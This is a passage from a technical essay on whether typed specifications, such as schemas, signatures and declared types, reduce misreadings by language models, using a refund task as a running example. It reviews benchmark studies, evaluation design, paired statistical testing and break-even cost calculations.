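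OCaml is rare in public code, so this may be mainly due to the models' unfamiliarity with it. Wu and colleagues note that one large public collection of code has about 200 GB each of Java and Python but only 12 GB of Rust, and even less OCaml. But unfamiliarity doesn't explain why four of the five models wrote 18% to 34% more tokens in Java than in Python, since Java is just as common. Types may account for some of that difference, but Java also requires more surrounding code than Python, and the study can't separate the two effects.

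The comparison changes again for someone paying for many tasks. The ratios in the table describe a typical problem, but a few very long runs can dominate the total bill. Sonnet's total tokens divided by the number of problems it solved was highest in Python, at 6,099, and lowest in Rust, at 4,534, among the four languages.

### From typed programs to typed specifications

All these comparisons measure models writing typed programs, which is only a rough proxy for people writing typed specifications. In Endoh's benchmark, the model had to write types for a whole program and satisfy a strict checker. In the refund task, the author declares a few types once, and the model only has to read them and fill them in, without learning an unfamiliar language.

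When a specification runs many times, the recurring cost is for the tokens its types add to each prompt. Suppose the refund tools and their comments take 300 tokens. At $5 per million input tokens, the price Oh and colleagues used for GPT-5.5, including them in 1,000 requests costs $1.50. Retries after invalid output would add to this, as would an extra call to put a finished answer into the required format. Even so, the author's time will probably cost more unless the number of requests is very high.

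### Keeping types current

A shop that begins to offer store credit has to change its refund specification in several places:

- the set of tools needs a new one, such as `give_credit(order, amount)`
- the comments on the other tools have to explain when to choose credit over a refund
- the payment software has to accept the new outcome
- the tests need examples of it

If the payment software is written in a typed language and lists every possible outcome, a type checker can flag each place that doesn't yet handle store credit, but it can't find a sentence in the prompt that still tells the model to refuse any customer who doesn't want money. Someone has to reread the prose parts of a specification whenever the types change.

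Of these comparisons, the second half of Endoh's benchmark, in which the agent extended an existing program, comes closest to measuring upkeep. For Python, strict types added 20 seconds to the first version and 31 seconds to the extension. For Ruby, types added 72 seconds to the first version and 42 to the extension. So there is no sign that the time types add consistently grows or shrinks after the first version. The extension also mostly added new commands. Upkeep is often harder than that, for example when it changes a rule that other code relies on, such as the rate limiter's rule for oversized requests.

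Adding types to something that already works can also change it. Java developers can mark which values may be missing, so that a checker can warn them before a missing value crashes the program. Researchers comparing tools that add these marks automatically found that developers who add them by hand also change what the code does, so that it passes the checker. The same could happen to a specification. An author who can't fit partial refunds into her types may be tempted to drop partial refunds from the policy, and she should treat that as a policy decision that needs approval.

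If the author doesn't keep a type up to date, it becomes too narrow. The escape value can give an early warning. When the model keeps using `not_a_refund` for the same kind of message, the author probably needs to add a new form. This only works if somebody reads those messages, and it won't reveal the cases where the model forces a request for credit into an ordinary refund.

Upkeep is also when the results on unfamiliar code matter most, since the person who changes a type is often not the one who wrote it. A limit of £500 on refunds might come from the law, from the payment software or from a guess. If the author records the reason beside the limit, the next person won't have to infer it from names and arithmetic:

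```
amount:  money in pounds, above 0 and at most 500
         (a manager must approve anything larger)
```

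## Evidence on whether typing reduces misreading

Types take work to choose, write and update, so an author needs to know whether they reduce misreading. She can't find out by comparing a typed specification with a vague one, because the typed version usually contains more information. Suppose one refund prompt contains only an instruction to deal with the customer's message, and another declares the three possible outcomes. If the second works better, that may be because it names the outcomes, which an ordinary sentence could also do.

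A fair test therefore gives the model the same information with and without types:

```
prose:  Approve the refund and give the amount in pounds,
        or refuse it and give a reason,
        or refer it and name a colleague.
```

typed:  Approved(amount: Pounds) | Refused(reason: text)
                                 | Referred(to: Colleague)
```

Both versions allow the same decisions, so any difference in the results comes from how the model handles the two forms.

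The test has to check whether outputs are correct as well as valid, because a type can prevent one kind of error and still allow another. A study that measured only whether outputs were valid would count a £40 refund as a success even if the customer wanted a new lamp. The most useful figure is the share of runs in which the model does what the author meant.

Declaring types often makes an author settle questions she had left open, such as what a rate limiter should do with a cost of zero. This is useful, but any other method that made her answer those questions would give the same benefit.

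### The same tools in prose and in a schema

Sigdel and Baral, in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, came closest to meeting both requirements. They gave a model tools for diagnosing software faults, such as searching logs, reading files and running tests. For each tool they wrote one contract listing its fields, types, permitted values, limits and examples. Software generated two versions from that contract, one a prose description and the other a JSON Schema. A third version used the same schemas but answered each invalid call with a detailed error message. A run could last 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

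They counted calls that broke the contract (interface misuse), calls that fitted it but couldn't run (for instance, because a file didn't exist), and semantic misuse. They classed a valid call as semantic misuse if it fitted none of the acceptable sequences of calls they had listed for that task.

| Average number of failed calls | Prose | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the contract | 5.39 | 3.72 |
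| Couldn't run | 0.54 | 0 |
| Semantic misuse | 0.93 | 3.03 |
| Total | 6.86 | 6.75 |

The schema prevented many invalid calls, but the total hardly changed, so the errors mostly moved from one category to another.

A call counts as semantic misuse only if it fits the contract, so a model that makes more valid calls has more opportunities for this kind of error. The rise in semantic misuse therefore doesn't show that the model understood the tasks less well with a schema. The four limits average seven steps, which suggests that nearly every step went wrong in both conditions. With such a weak model, a call that became valid was still unlikely to be useful.

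The model was a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, and it completed none of the tasks in any condition. The planned main measure, success within three or five steps, was therefore zero throughout and couldn't be used to compare the two forms. The effective sample was also smaller than the 276 scored runs, because there were only eight tasks and the three repeats of each run used deterministic decoding, so the repeats may have been nearly identical. The detailed error messages made no difference to the averages, perhaps because the model couldn't use them.

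The types in this study also described the tools, while the task itself was written in prose. A schema for `search_logs` defines how to write a search but not what the user wants to know. So even if the experiment had succeeded, it would have measured tool misuse more directly than misreading of requests.

Human programmers show a similar split between form and meaning. In the controlled experiment *Do Static Type Systems Improve the Maintainability of Software Systems?*, 33 people fixed or completed programs in both Java, whose compiler checks types, and Groovy, which can leave type errors until the program runs. They fixed type errors faster in Java, but took about as long in either language to fix errors of meaning. They were able to do the tasks, so inability doesn't explain the similar times. But the researchers avoided loops and recursion to keep the times comparable, and most tasks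 took only minutes, so the result may not apply to harder work.

No published study seems to have repeated the comparison of prose and types on a strong 2026 model. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) has a design that could be adapted to do so. It gives GPT-5.4 identical code-quality requirements, once as a paragraph and once as JSON with separate fields for intent, constraints and acceptance criteria, while keeping the task wording and settings the same. The JSON fields only sort the requirements under headings and don't declare which values the program's inputs and outputs may take, so the study tests the effect of structure rather than types.

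### Signatures carry more than types

A larger experiment from 2024 did find a benefit from function signatures. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, took 221 functions from real Python projects and asked models to write them from a short description. They then added up to five things to each prompt:

- the function's signature
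- two examples of an input and its output
- a list of available packages
- an instruction to reason step by step
- an instruction to act as a developer who follows good practice

The combinations made 32 versions of each prompt, and three models ran each version three times. GPT-4o's test pass rate ranged from 47.1% with the reasoning instruction alone to 57.5% with the signature and the examples. Only the signature and the examples had a statistically significant effect on correctness, and for Mistral's model only the signature did.

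Khojah and colleagues attribute the benefit to type information, but the example prompt in their paper contains no declared types:

```
description:  Convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format.
signature:    hydrate_time(nanoseconds, tz=None)
```

This signature names the function and its inputs, and it includes a second, optional input, a time zone, which is missing from the description. Without the signature, a model could write a reasonable function with one input, and any test that supplied a time zone would fail. Khojah and colleagues found that prompts without a signature often led to functions that took the wrong number of inputs or took them in the wrong order. Because the signature added information that the tests required, the experiment doesn't compare two forms of the same specification.

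As in the tool study, when GPT-4o or Llama 3 had the signature and still failed, its function was more likely to run and return the wrong result than when it failed without it. This again follows partly from how failures are counted, because a function has to run before a test can find its result wrong.

Names can have a large effect of their own. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, rewrote programming exercises in vaguer language and ran ten models on both versions. One signature from HumanEval changed like this:

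```
before:  intersperse(numbers: List[int], delimeter: int) -> List[int]
after:   place_between(items, filler)
```

The models' HumanEval scores fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points after edits that removed the types along with the original names and wording, so the loss can't be attributed to the types alone.

A further test reworded the description but kept the function's name. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96.3% on this version, about the same as its original 95.7%, but 89.0% on the fully vaguer version. Most of GPT-5 mini's drop, by contrast, came from the new wording. The effect of the name may have little to do with clarity. HumanEval has circulated widely since before these models existed, so a familiar function name may just help a model recall a solution from its training data.

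### Typed prompts for ordinary language tasks

An earlier study applied typed notation to tasks outside programming. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions*, rewrote the instructions for 132 language tasks as short functions in a Python-like notation. In one of them, the model has to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative:

```
generate_sentiment(sentence: str) -> str
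    For positive sentiment return "positive",
    else return "negative".

    if sentiment_is_positive(sentence):
        return "positive"
    return "negative"
```

Across four small models, these prompts raised the score on classification tasks by 7 to 16 points. Here are the results for two of the models, on a measure where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Prose | Pseudo-code |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2B | 0.239 | 0.354 |
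| CodeGen 6B | 0.215 | 0.375 |

Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.362, so the typed prompts raised these two models from well below that level to roughly that level. Neither model had been trained to follow instructions, which is partly why the researchers chose them and probably why the prose prompts worked so badly. Current models follow prose far better, so they have less to gain from typed prompts.

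The types in these prompts also ruled out very few readings. The function above returns `str`, which allows any text, so "fairly cheerful" would satisfy the type. An enumeration of "positive" and "negative" would have excluded it, but Mishra and colleagues avoided enumerations where they could. The two permitted answers appear only in the function's description and body.

Mishra and colleagues tried not to add steps that the original instructions lacked, so the study comes fairly close to holding the information constant. But many prompts gave the instructions twice, first in prose and then as code, and this repetition may have helped. The researchers removed parts of the prompts and found that the comments, the prose description and the structure of the code all contributed to the improvement. On question-answering tasks, the typed prompts helped the two CodeGen models but not the two models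 from the BLOOM family, which had less specialised training in code.

### Formal notation and current models

Results from 2026 suggest that strong models work better from prose than from a complete formal specification. *VeriContest* (2026) is a collection of competitive programming problems, each with a prose description and a formal specification written for Verus, a tool for proving that Rust programs are correct. Models wrote Rust code from the prose, the formal specification, or both.

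Every model did worse with the formal specification alone than with the prose alone. Providing both raised accuracy over the formal specification alone, from 77.4% to 84.5% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.6% to 89.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But accuracy was still lower with both than with the prose alone. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 95.4% with the prose and 80.6% with both.

If the two descriptions agree, adding the second can't allow a new reading, so the loss must come from how the model processes the text. *VeriContest* suggests that during training, models have seen many programming problems in prose but few formal specifications paired with code, and that the notation adds unfamiliar syntax and distinctions between types. For example, if a model copied some of that notation into its program, the program might not compile even though the model had understood the problem. An accuracy score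 alone doesn't distinguish such errors from misreadings.

These specifications are full formal descriptions, which are much harder to read than a list of three refund outcomes, so the results don't imply that ordinary types do harm. But they suggest that an author who adds types should keep a prose explanation and test the two together, instead of assuming that more precision can't hurt.

Changing the notation may also fail to correct a misunderstanding. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026), models read an existing program and wrote a specification of its behaviour in JavaScript or TLA+, a formal language for describing systems. One model, mistral-large, left out the same condition about partial approvals in both languages. The paper concludes that the model misunderstood the program, since a problem with one notation would not have appeared in the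 other. The experiment tested how models write specifications, but a model reading one could plausibly make the same kind of mistake.

### When removing a constraint helps

Extra information can mislead a model even when it is correct and in plain language. Besides making exercises vaguer, Akli and colleagues removed one constraint from each prompt, and separately added typing and formatting errors. They did this for HumanEval and for 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, whose descriptions are much more detailed. The table shows the average change in the share of problems solved, in percentage points:

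| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one constraint | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Use vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Add typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

A HumanEval prompt is a signature with a short description, averaging 231 characters, so a constraint usually appears only once. A LiveCodeBench prompt also has a list of limits, a description of the input format and several worked examples. If a constraint is missing from one part, the model can often recover it from another. The benefit of a type likewise depends heavily on how much the surrounding prose explains.

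The average change on LiveCodeBench was small because losses and gains partly offset each other. Removing a constraint broke an average of 38.7 correct solutions per model and fixed 29.4 incorrect ones.

In one of the repaired problems, the task is to find the shortest journey that visits every city in a road network with no loops. A traveller who returned to the start would use each road twice, but she can stop at the last city and skip the journey back. This saves at most the length of the longest path between any two cities, so the answer is twice the total length of the roads, minus that path. In the sample, the roads have a total length of 9 and the longest path is 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. With the original prompt, the model subtracted the longest single road, which has length 4, and got 14. When the researchers deleted the line stating that each road's length is between 1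 and 1,000,000,000, the model found the right method. They think the large limit, together with a note warning of overflow, had steered the model towards a different solution.

The deleted line amounts to a refinement type. For 27 problems, removing a constraint fixed the solutions of at least two models, and in 20 of these the constraint was, like the deleted line, a limit on a value or size. Some constraints also seemed to make models write code for the wrong input format, perhaps because the constraints matched the style of a particular programming website.

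These explanations are plausible for individual cases, but chance could produce much of the pattern. Each model wrote only one program per prompt, and almost any edit can change which problems a model happens to solve. The paper's totals imply that typos and formatting errors, which don't make a task clearer, repaired 296 solutions across the ten models, about as many as the 294 repaired by removing constraints.

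The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each model's repairs had fallen at random among the 1,055 problems, about 30 problems would have improved for two or more models, and 27 did. A better test would run each version many times and compare success rates. Until someone does that, the study is a reason to check whether a new constraint helps, but it doesn't show that constraints often mislead.

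### Length and form

A longer specification isn't necessarily more useful. In *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents*, Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to specify and build a program that converts database scripts from Oracle's format to PostgreSQL's. Amazon's agent, Kiro, wrote a specification of about 1,597 lines, while Google's Gemini wrote about 193. The researchers then had agents build the program from each other's specifications. When Kiro used Gemini's specification instead of its own, the share of its converted scripts with valid syntax rose from 33.7% to 43.5%.

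The study also includes a rough test of whether a specification's form matters. When Gemini worked from Kiro's specification, at most 2.3% of the converted scripts were valid. When Gemini first rewrote that specification in its preferred form, the figure rose to 43.6%. Both versions came from the same document, so the form seems to have mattered. But when GitHub Copilot rewrote Kiro's specification, its share of valid scripts fell from 43.4% to 14.1%. Perhaps each form suits some agents better than others, as Liu and colleagues found for equivalent layouts of tools. The rewriting may also have added or lost information, which the study didn't control for.

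These figures vary so much between runs that small differences mean little. When Grynets and colleagues repeated the test of Gemini with Kiro's specification, the measured similarity between its scripts and the correct ones fell from 0.68 to 0.035. They describe the second run as confirming the first, but it confirmed only the low share of valid scripts. The evaluation used 1,802 scripts, but a single faulty program could spoil all of them, so for comparing specifications, each program an agent built is closer to one observation than to 1,802.

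### How much clearer instructions can achieve

Types can help only to the extent that misreadings cause failures. One way to estimate this is to make the instructions as clear as possible and count how many failures disappear. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, did this with OSWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates ordinary desktop software. They found the success criteria in each task's scoring code, then rewrote the instruction to state them without giving away the solution.

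| Model | One run, original | One run, clarified | All three runs, original | All three runs, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

The last two columns show the share of tasks the agent completed in all three attempts. All the figures rose, but Kimi's gain in that share was not statistically significant.

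The clarified instructions were still in prose and contained more information than the originals, so this was not a test of types. The results still give a rough idea of how much types could help on these tasks. Clarification removed about a quarter of GPT-5's failures on a single run and about a tenth of the other two models' failures. A type written in advance would seldom contain more information about what counts as success than the scoring code does, so it would probably not prevent many more misreadings than clarification did.

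Some misunderstandings only show up once the agent starts work. In another condition, a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failed attempt, and the agent could try again up to five times. GPT-5 then succeeded 73.0% of the time, Claude 77.4% and Kimi 72.7%. Part of this improvement came from the extra attempts. When the agents learned only that they had failed, their success rates were 64.5%, 73.2% and 62.3%. For Claude, that rate was as good as with clarified instructions from the start.

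Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the unreliable results. They ran three smaller models at temperature zero and controlled other sources of randomness in the computation. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. Removing randomness therefore can't reliably substitute for clearer instructions.

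Filling in a form might give people who write specifications some of the same benefit. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which people use a model to complete a programming task. Everyone starts with the same task description. One group can start prompting straight away, another must first write down the goal, inputs and outputs, acceptance criteria and constraints, and a third must first complete a more detailed specification. People who complete the forms have to settle questions that the first group can ignore. As with the clarified computer tasks, any improvement might come from those decisions, whether or not the form contains types.

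### How much depends on the wording

Many tasks are hard for reasons that no specification can remove. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, examined 45,769 tasks in which an agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B tried to fix or extend existing software. They used measurements of the correct solution, the existing code and the wording of the request to train a program to predict whether the agent would succeed at least once.

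In the table, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Information used for the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Wording of the request | 0.599 |
| Existing code | 0.839 |
| Correct solution | 0.846 |
| Existing code and correct solution | 0.861 |
| All three | 0.863 |

Wording alone predicted little, and adding it to the other measurements made almost no difference. The agent failed most often when the solution required deleting many lines or making changes in several separate places.

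Wording appeared to matter more for tasks of middling difficulty. A feature of the wording was one of the five strongest influences on the predicted chance of success for 70.3% of tasks with a prediction close to the average, compared with 26.8% of the easiest tasks and 6.8% of the hardest. A specification probably makes the most difference when a task is neither trivial nor hopeless, but the pattern is partly a result of selecting tasks by their predictions. A prediction ends up near the average when the other influences are weak or cancel out, and when they are weak, wording is more likely to rank among the top five.

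The low score is also weaker evidence about specifications than it seems. Al-Haque and Johnson measured features that can make a sentence hard to follow, such as the length of the request, the number of pronouns per sentence and the number of phrases that could attach to more than one word. These features don't show whether the request leaves out something the agent needs. The bookkeeper's billing request has 24 readings, but it would look fairly clear by these measures because it is short and contains no pronouns.

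## Testing a typed specification and deciding whether it pays

The published results differ so much between models and tasks that an author can't infer from them whether types will help with her own. She can find out with a small test:

1. List the plausible readings of the task, and write cases on which they give different results.
2. Write two versions of the specification with the same information, one with types and one in prose.
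3. Run each version several times on every case, with the model and tools that will do the real work.
4. Score each result against the intended reading.
5. Sort the failures into breaches of form, misreadings and failures of skill.
6. Compare the two versions case by case.

### Cases that separate the readings

The message about the broken lamp is a good test case because its four readings give different amounts: £40, £45, £80 and £85. If the order were for a single lamp with free delivery, all four readings would give £40, and a model could pass while following the wrong reading.

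Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, studied such cases using 20 kinds of programming task, each with two valid rules. A request to remove duplicates from a list, for example, might mean keeping the items in order of first appearance or sorting them. They ran each program on 30 new inputs for which the rules give different results and, where possible, on up to ten for which the rules agree, because a program that fails one of those is following neither rule. A program counted as following a rule only if it passed every input.

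Some test cases should require a reading the model wouldn't choose by default. Given only the open description, Qwen3.8-27B followed the first rule of each pair 81.4% of the time and the second 14.7%. If every test case had required the first rule, even an ambiguous specification would have scored well.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 cases taken from real failures. Each case should have a known correct answer, and two experts judging it independently should reach the same verdict. The set should include cases where the behavior should occur and cases where it shouldn't, so the refund test needs both refund requests and messages that call for `not_a_refund`. No test case should appear in the prompt as an example.

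The scoring can be wrong too. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one check rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991. After researchers at Anthropic fixed several such faults and ran the model in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. If a capable model never passes a case in many attempts, the author should first suspect that the case is faulty. She should also read some outputs herself.

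### Sorting the failures

Both versions should ask for the same output format, and the same program should read the results. The author can then sort each failure like this:

| What happened | Kind of failure | Example with the broken lamp | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output doesn't fit the format | Breach of form | The text "£40" where a number belongs | Return the error, or block invalid tokens |
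| The result matches another reading | Misreading | £80, for both lamps | State the rule or supply the value |
| The result matches no reading | Probably a failure of skill | £37 | A better model or a simpler task |

She can check the last two by running the case again with the intended reading stated in full. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the two strongest models followed both rules every time when the prompt stated them in words, so inability didn't cause their failures with less direct instructions. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B followed the second rule only 43.3% of the time even when the prompt stated it, so inability did cause many of its failures.

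The results can also guide revisions. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote trial programs and tests from a draft specification, and another agent corrected the passages that had caused failures. This cycle repeated until the specification accounted for fewer than 5% of the failures in the generated tests. An author who revises her specification this way needs new cases for the final comparison, because she has fitted it to the old ones.

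### Why every run should succeed

One run per case is too few. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard benchmark. Scores from single passes through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a gain of two or three points may be noise. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation.

Averaging several runs helps, but the average hides how the failures are distributed. Here are two invented specifications, each tested three times on 40 cases, with an average success rate of 75%:

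| | Success on each case | Cases right in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| First specification | 75% on every case | About 17 |
| Second specification | 30 cases always right, 10 always wrong | 30 |

With the first, the chance of three successes in a row is only 0.75³, or 42%, and the author can't rely on any particular case. With the second, she can rely on 30 cases and look for a misreading in the ten that consistently fail. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that a strong agent that operates desktop software completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

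Three successful runs are still limited evidence. A case that succeeds 90% of the time will pass all three about 73% of the time. More runs make the test stricter, which is worth the expense if a single error would be serious.

### A paired comparison

Because both versions run on the same cases, the author can compare them case by case. Suppose she has 40 cases and runs each version three times, counting a case as right only if all three runs succeed. These results are invented:

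| | Typed version right | Typed version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose version right | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Prose version wrong | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 31 | 9 | 40 |

The typed version is right on 31 cases and the prose version on 24. In 29 cases the versions agree, so these cases can't show which is better. *McNemar's test* uses only the other 11. If types made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either version, like the toss of a fair coin. The test asks how often 11 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as nine to two:

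$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 11 + 55}{2^{11}} = 0.065$$

The numbers 1, 11 and 55 count the ways to get zero, one and two heads, and the factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time. The result is suggestive but misses the usual 5% threshold, even though the difference between 60% and 77.5% looks large.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used a common approximation to this test, $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, where $b$ cases improved and $c$ got worse. Here it gives 49/11 = 4.45, which corresponds to a probability of 3.5%, so the result would have looked significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the exact calculation when fewer than 25 cases differ. An author with 40 cases should do the same.

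Although she ran each version 120 times, she has only 40 observations, because repeated runs measure each case more precisely but don't add cases. Near-duplicate cases, such as ten messages that differ only in which lamp broke, also add little. Liang and colleagues wrote six variants of each of 20 kinds of task, but treated each kind as one unit when they estimated uncertainty.

If few cases change from unreliable to fully reliable, she can instead compare the number of successful runs per case, which can reveal smaller gains. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues clarified the instructions for Kimi 2.5, the number of successes per task rose significantly, but the number of fully reliable tasks did not.

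Comparing several versions also raises the chance of a false alarm. With three independent comparisons at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends accounting for both the pairing of the questions and the number of comparisons. A simple, cautious correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 1.7% here.

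The author should repeat the test when she changes the model, because Grynets and colleagues found that a specification can work with one agent and fail badly with another.

### Signs of trouble

Some problems are visible without a formal comparison. If all the outputs are valid but many are wrong, the types allow the model's misreadings of the task. Stricter limits on the same fields will rarely help, so the specification probably needs a sentence that states the missing rule.

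Frequent escape values suggest that the types are too narrow or that the comment on the escape value is too vague. If the author expected `not_a_refund` for about 2% of messages and the model uses it for 15%, she should read a sample of those messages before changing anything. Too few escape values may mean that the model is forcing unsuitable requests into the ordinary forms.

A third sign is a default value that nobody chose. Suppose the billing software fills an empty currency field with pounds. Every invoice will have a valid currency, even for customers who pay in dollars. The author can look for fields that nearly always contain the same value and ask who chose it. A test case whose correct value differs from the default will show whether the model fills in the field.

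Reviewers should also be able to explain each type by giving one value it accepts, one it rejects and why they differ. Even experts can miss a gap in a specification, though. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a formal specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a function that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

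An automated check found that gap, and an author can do a version of the check by hand before she runs a model. Lahiri calls a specification *sound* if it accepts the correct outputs, and *complete* to the extent that it rejects altered ones. For the broken lamp, the limits "above zero and at most £500" accept the correct £40. If the author alters it to −£40, £4,000, £45 and £80, the limits reject only the first two. The alterations should resemble mistakes that a model might make, or the completeness score will be misleadingly high.

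### The break-even point

Typing pays when it saves more than it costs. Let $N$ be the number of runs, $d$ the fall in the misreading rate, $L$ the cost of one misreading, $A$ the cost of authoring the types and $r$ the extra cost of each run. Typing pays when

$$N d L > A + N r$$

If $dL$ is greater than $r$, this happens once $N$ exceeds $A/(dL - r)$. Otherwise typing never pays, however many times the specification runs.

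Suppose a specification has twelve typed fields, and each takes 136 seconds to write, the average time for a correct answer in the study of programmers adding units. Writing them all takes 27.2 minutes. If a misreading takes 15 minutes to correct, lowering the misreading rate by 5 percentage points saves 0.75 minutes per run and recovers the writing time after 37 runs. With a reduction of 1 point, this takes 182 runs. Both figures ignore running costs.

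The table varies these assumptions. Apart from the 136 seconds behind the 27.2 minutes, all the inputs are invented:

| Authoring cost | Cost of a misreading | Fall in misreadings | Extra cost per run | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.2 min | 15 min | 5 points | 0 | 37 |
| 27.2 min | 15 min | 1 point | 0 | 182 |
| 60 min | 15 min | 5 points | 0 | 80 |
| 27.2 min | 1 min | 5 points | 0 | 544 |
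| 27.2 min | 15 min | 1 point | 0.1 min | 544 |
| 27.2 min | 15 min | 1 point | 0.15 min | Never |
| 27.2 min | 40 hours | 0.1 point | 0 | 12 |

The extra staff time per run is easy to overlook. If the typed version unnecessarily sends an extra 2% of requests to staff, and each takes five minutes, that adds 0.1 minutes per run. This triples the break-even point for a fall of 1 point, and at 3% the extra referrals cancel the whole benefit.

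The effort counted for a typed specification should include writing it and maintaining it later, but not deciding what the task requires, since a good prose specification needs those decisions too.

The reduction in misreadings is the hardest figure to estimate. It should come from the average misreading rate per run, not the share of cases that succeed every time. Because the author chose ambiguous test cases, the figure also needs adjusting for how often such cases occur in ordinary use. If types reduce misreadings by 20 percentage points on those cases, but only one real request in ten is like them, the reduction in ordinary use is about 2 points.

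The last row is a misreading that takes a working week to fix, such as a payment to the wrong supplier that lawyers have to recover. Typing breaks even after only 12 runs on average, but the author will almost certainly see no benefit in those 12. She can't measure the fall in errors with a small test either, because she would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one error that occurs once in a thousand runs. She can, however, write a bad output of exactly that kind and confirm that the type rejects it. If it does, and the check takes little effort to add, she should probably include it without waiting for statistical evidence.

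### What else the same time could buy

An author with half an hour could write examples or tests instead of types, or let the model ask questions. No study has compared these approaches with types at equal effort, but recent work gives some idea of what each achieves.

If she already knows the rule, she should first state it in words. Liang and colleagues gave models either the rule itself or three tests whose expected outputs illustrated it. The table shows how often the resulting programs followed the intended rule:

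| Model | First rule, in words | First rule, from tests | Second rule, in words | Second rule, from tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 95.6% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 92.5% | 100% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 88.1% | 88.6% | 32.5% |

The tests worked well when they agreed with the model's usual reading and much less well when they contradicted it. The models ran with their reasoning mode off, and larger models may learn more from examples. But a sentence such as "keep the first occurrence of each value" takes less than a minute to write. A type would often do worse than either the tests or the sentence. For example, both rules for removing duplicates return a list of integers, so the return type can't distinguish them.

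Adding examples to a description can still help. On MBPP+, a set of short programming exercises, showing the five models correct outputs along with the inputs raised their scores by 3.5 to 7.5 points over showing the inputs alone. There was no clear gain on harder competition problems. Wrong outputs lowered Qwen3.8-27B's MBPP+ score by 32 points compared with correct ones, so an author has good reason to check her examples carefully.

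Tests that catch more faults don't necessarily make better examples in a prompt. Liang and colleagues compared sets of three tests that caught 92.3% of a collection of faulty programs with sets that caught 62.0%. Models shown the stronger sets scored at most 1.1 points higher, and some scored slightly lower. The stronger sets are still much more useful for checking the finished program.

Tests can also help an author discover what she wants. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), a model writes several candidate programs and some tests. The system, TiCoder, favours the test that splits the candidates most evenly and asks the user whether that test is right, so either answer removes many candidates. In the refund task, it might ask whether one broken lamp from order 4417 should get an £80 refund, and a "no" would remove every program that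 refunds £80 in that case.

In a study of this method, 15 programmers each judged five candidate programs for three tasks:

| | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 328 s |
| Confirm or reject two tests | 84% | 284 s |
| Supply the expected output for two tests | 64% | 254 s |

Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, not the differences in time. At 284 seconds per task, the programmers could have judged nearly six tasks in the time it takes to declare types for twelve fields. But the study was small, and GPT-3.5 wrote the faulty candidates, which were probably worse than those current models would write.

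Confirming an output seems easier than supplying one. In one task, the programmers had to find the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that a wrong answer makes the system discard every correct program, so users need a way to skip a test they are unsure about.

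A third possibility is to have the model ask clarifying questions, but current models still miss most of the key ones. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 419 programming tasks with gaps and 80 without, allowing up to five questions per task. GPT-5.5 with a direct instruction asked only 15% of the key questions, though 59% of the questions it did ask were key ones.

Their own method generates many candidate questions, discards those that the text already answers, and proposes two plausible answers to each of the rest. It writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps a question only if the two answers lead to consistently different results. With this method, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the key questions, and 50% of the questions it asked were key. An author can apply the same test to a proposed type and leave out a field if choosing between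 two plausible values for it would never change the result.

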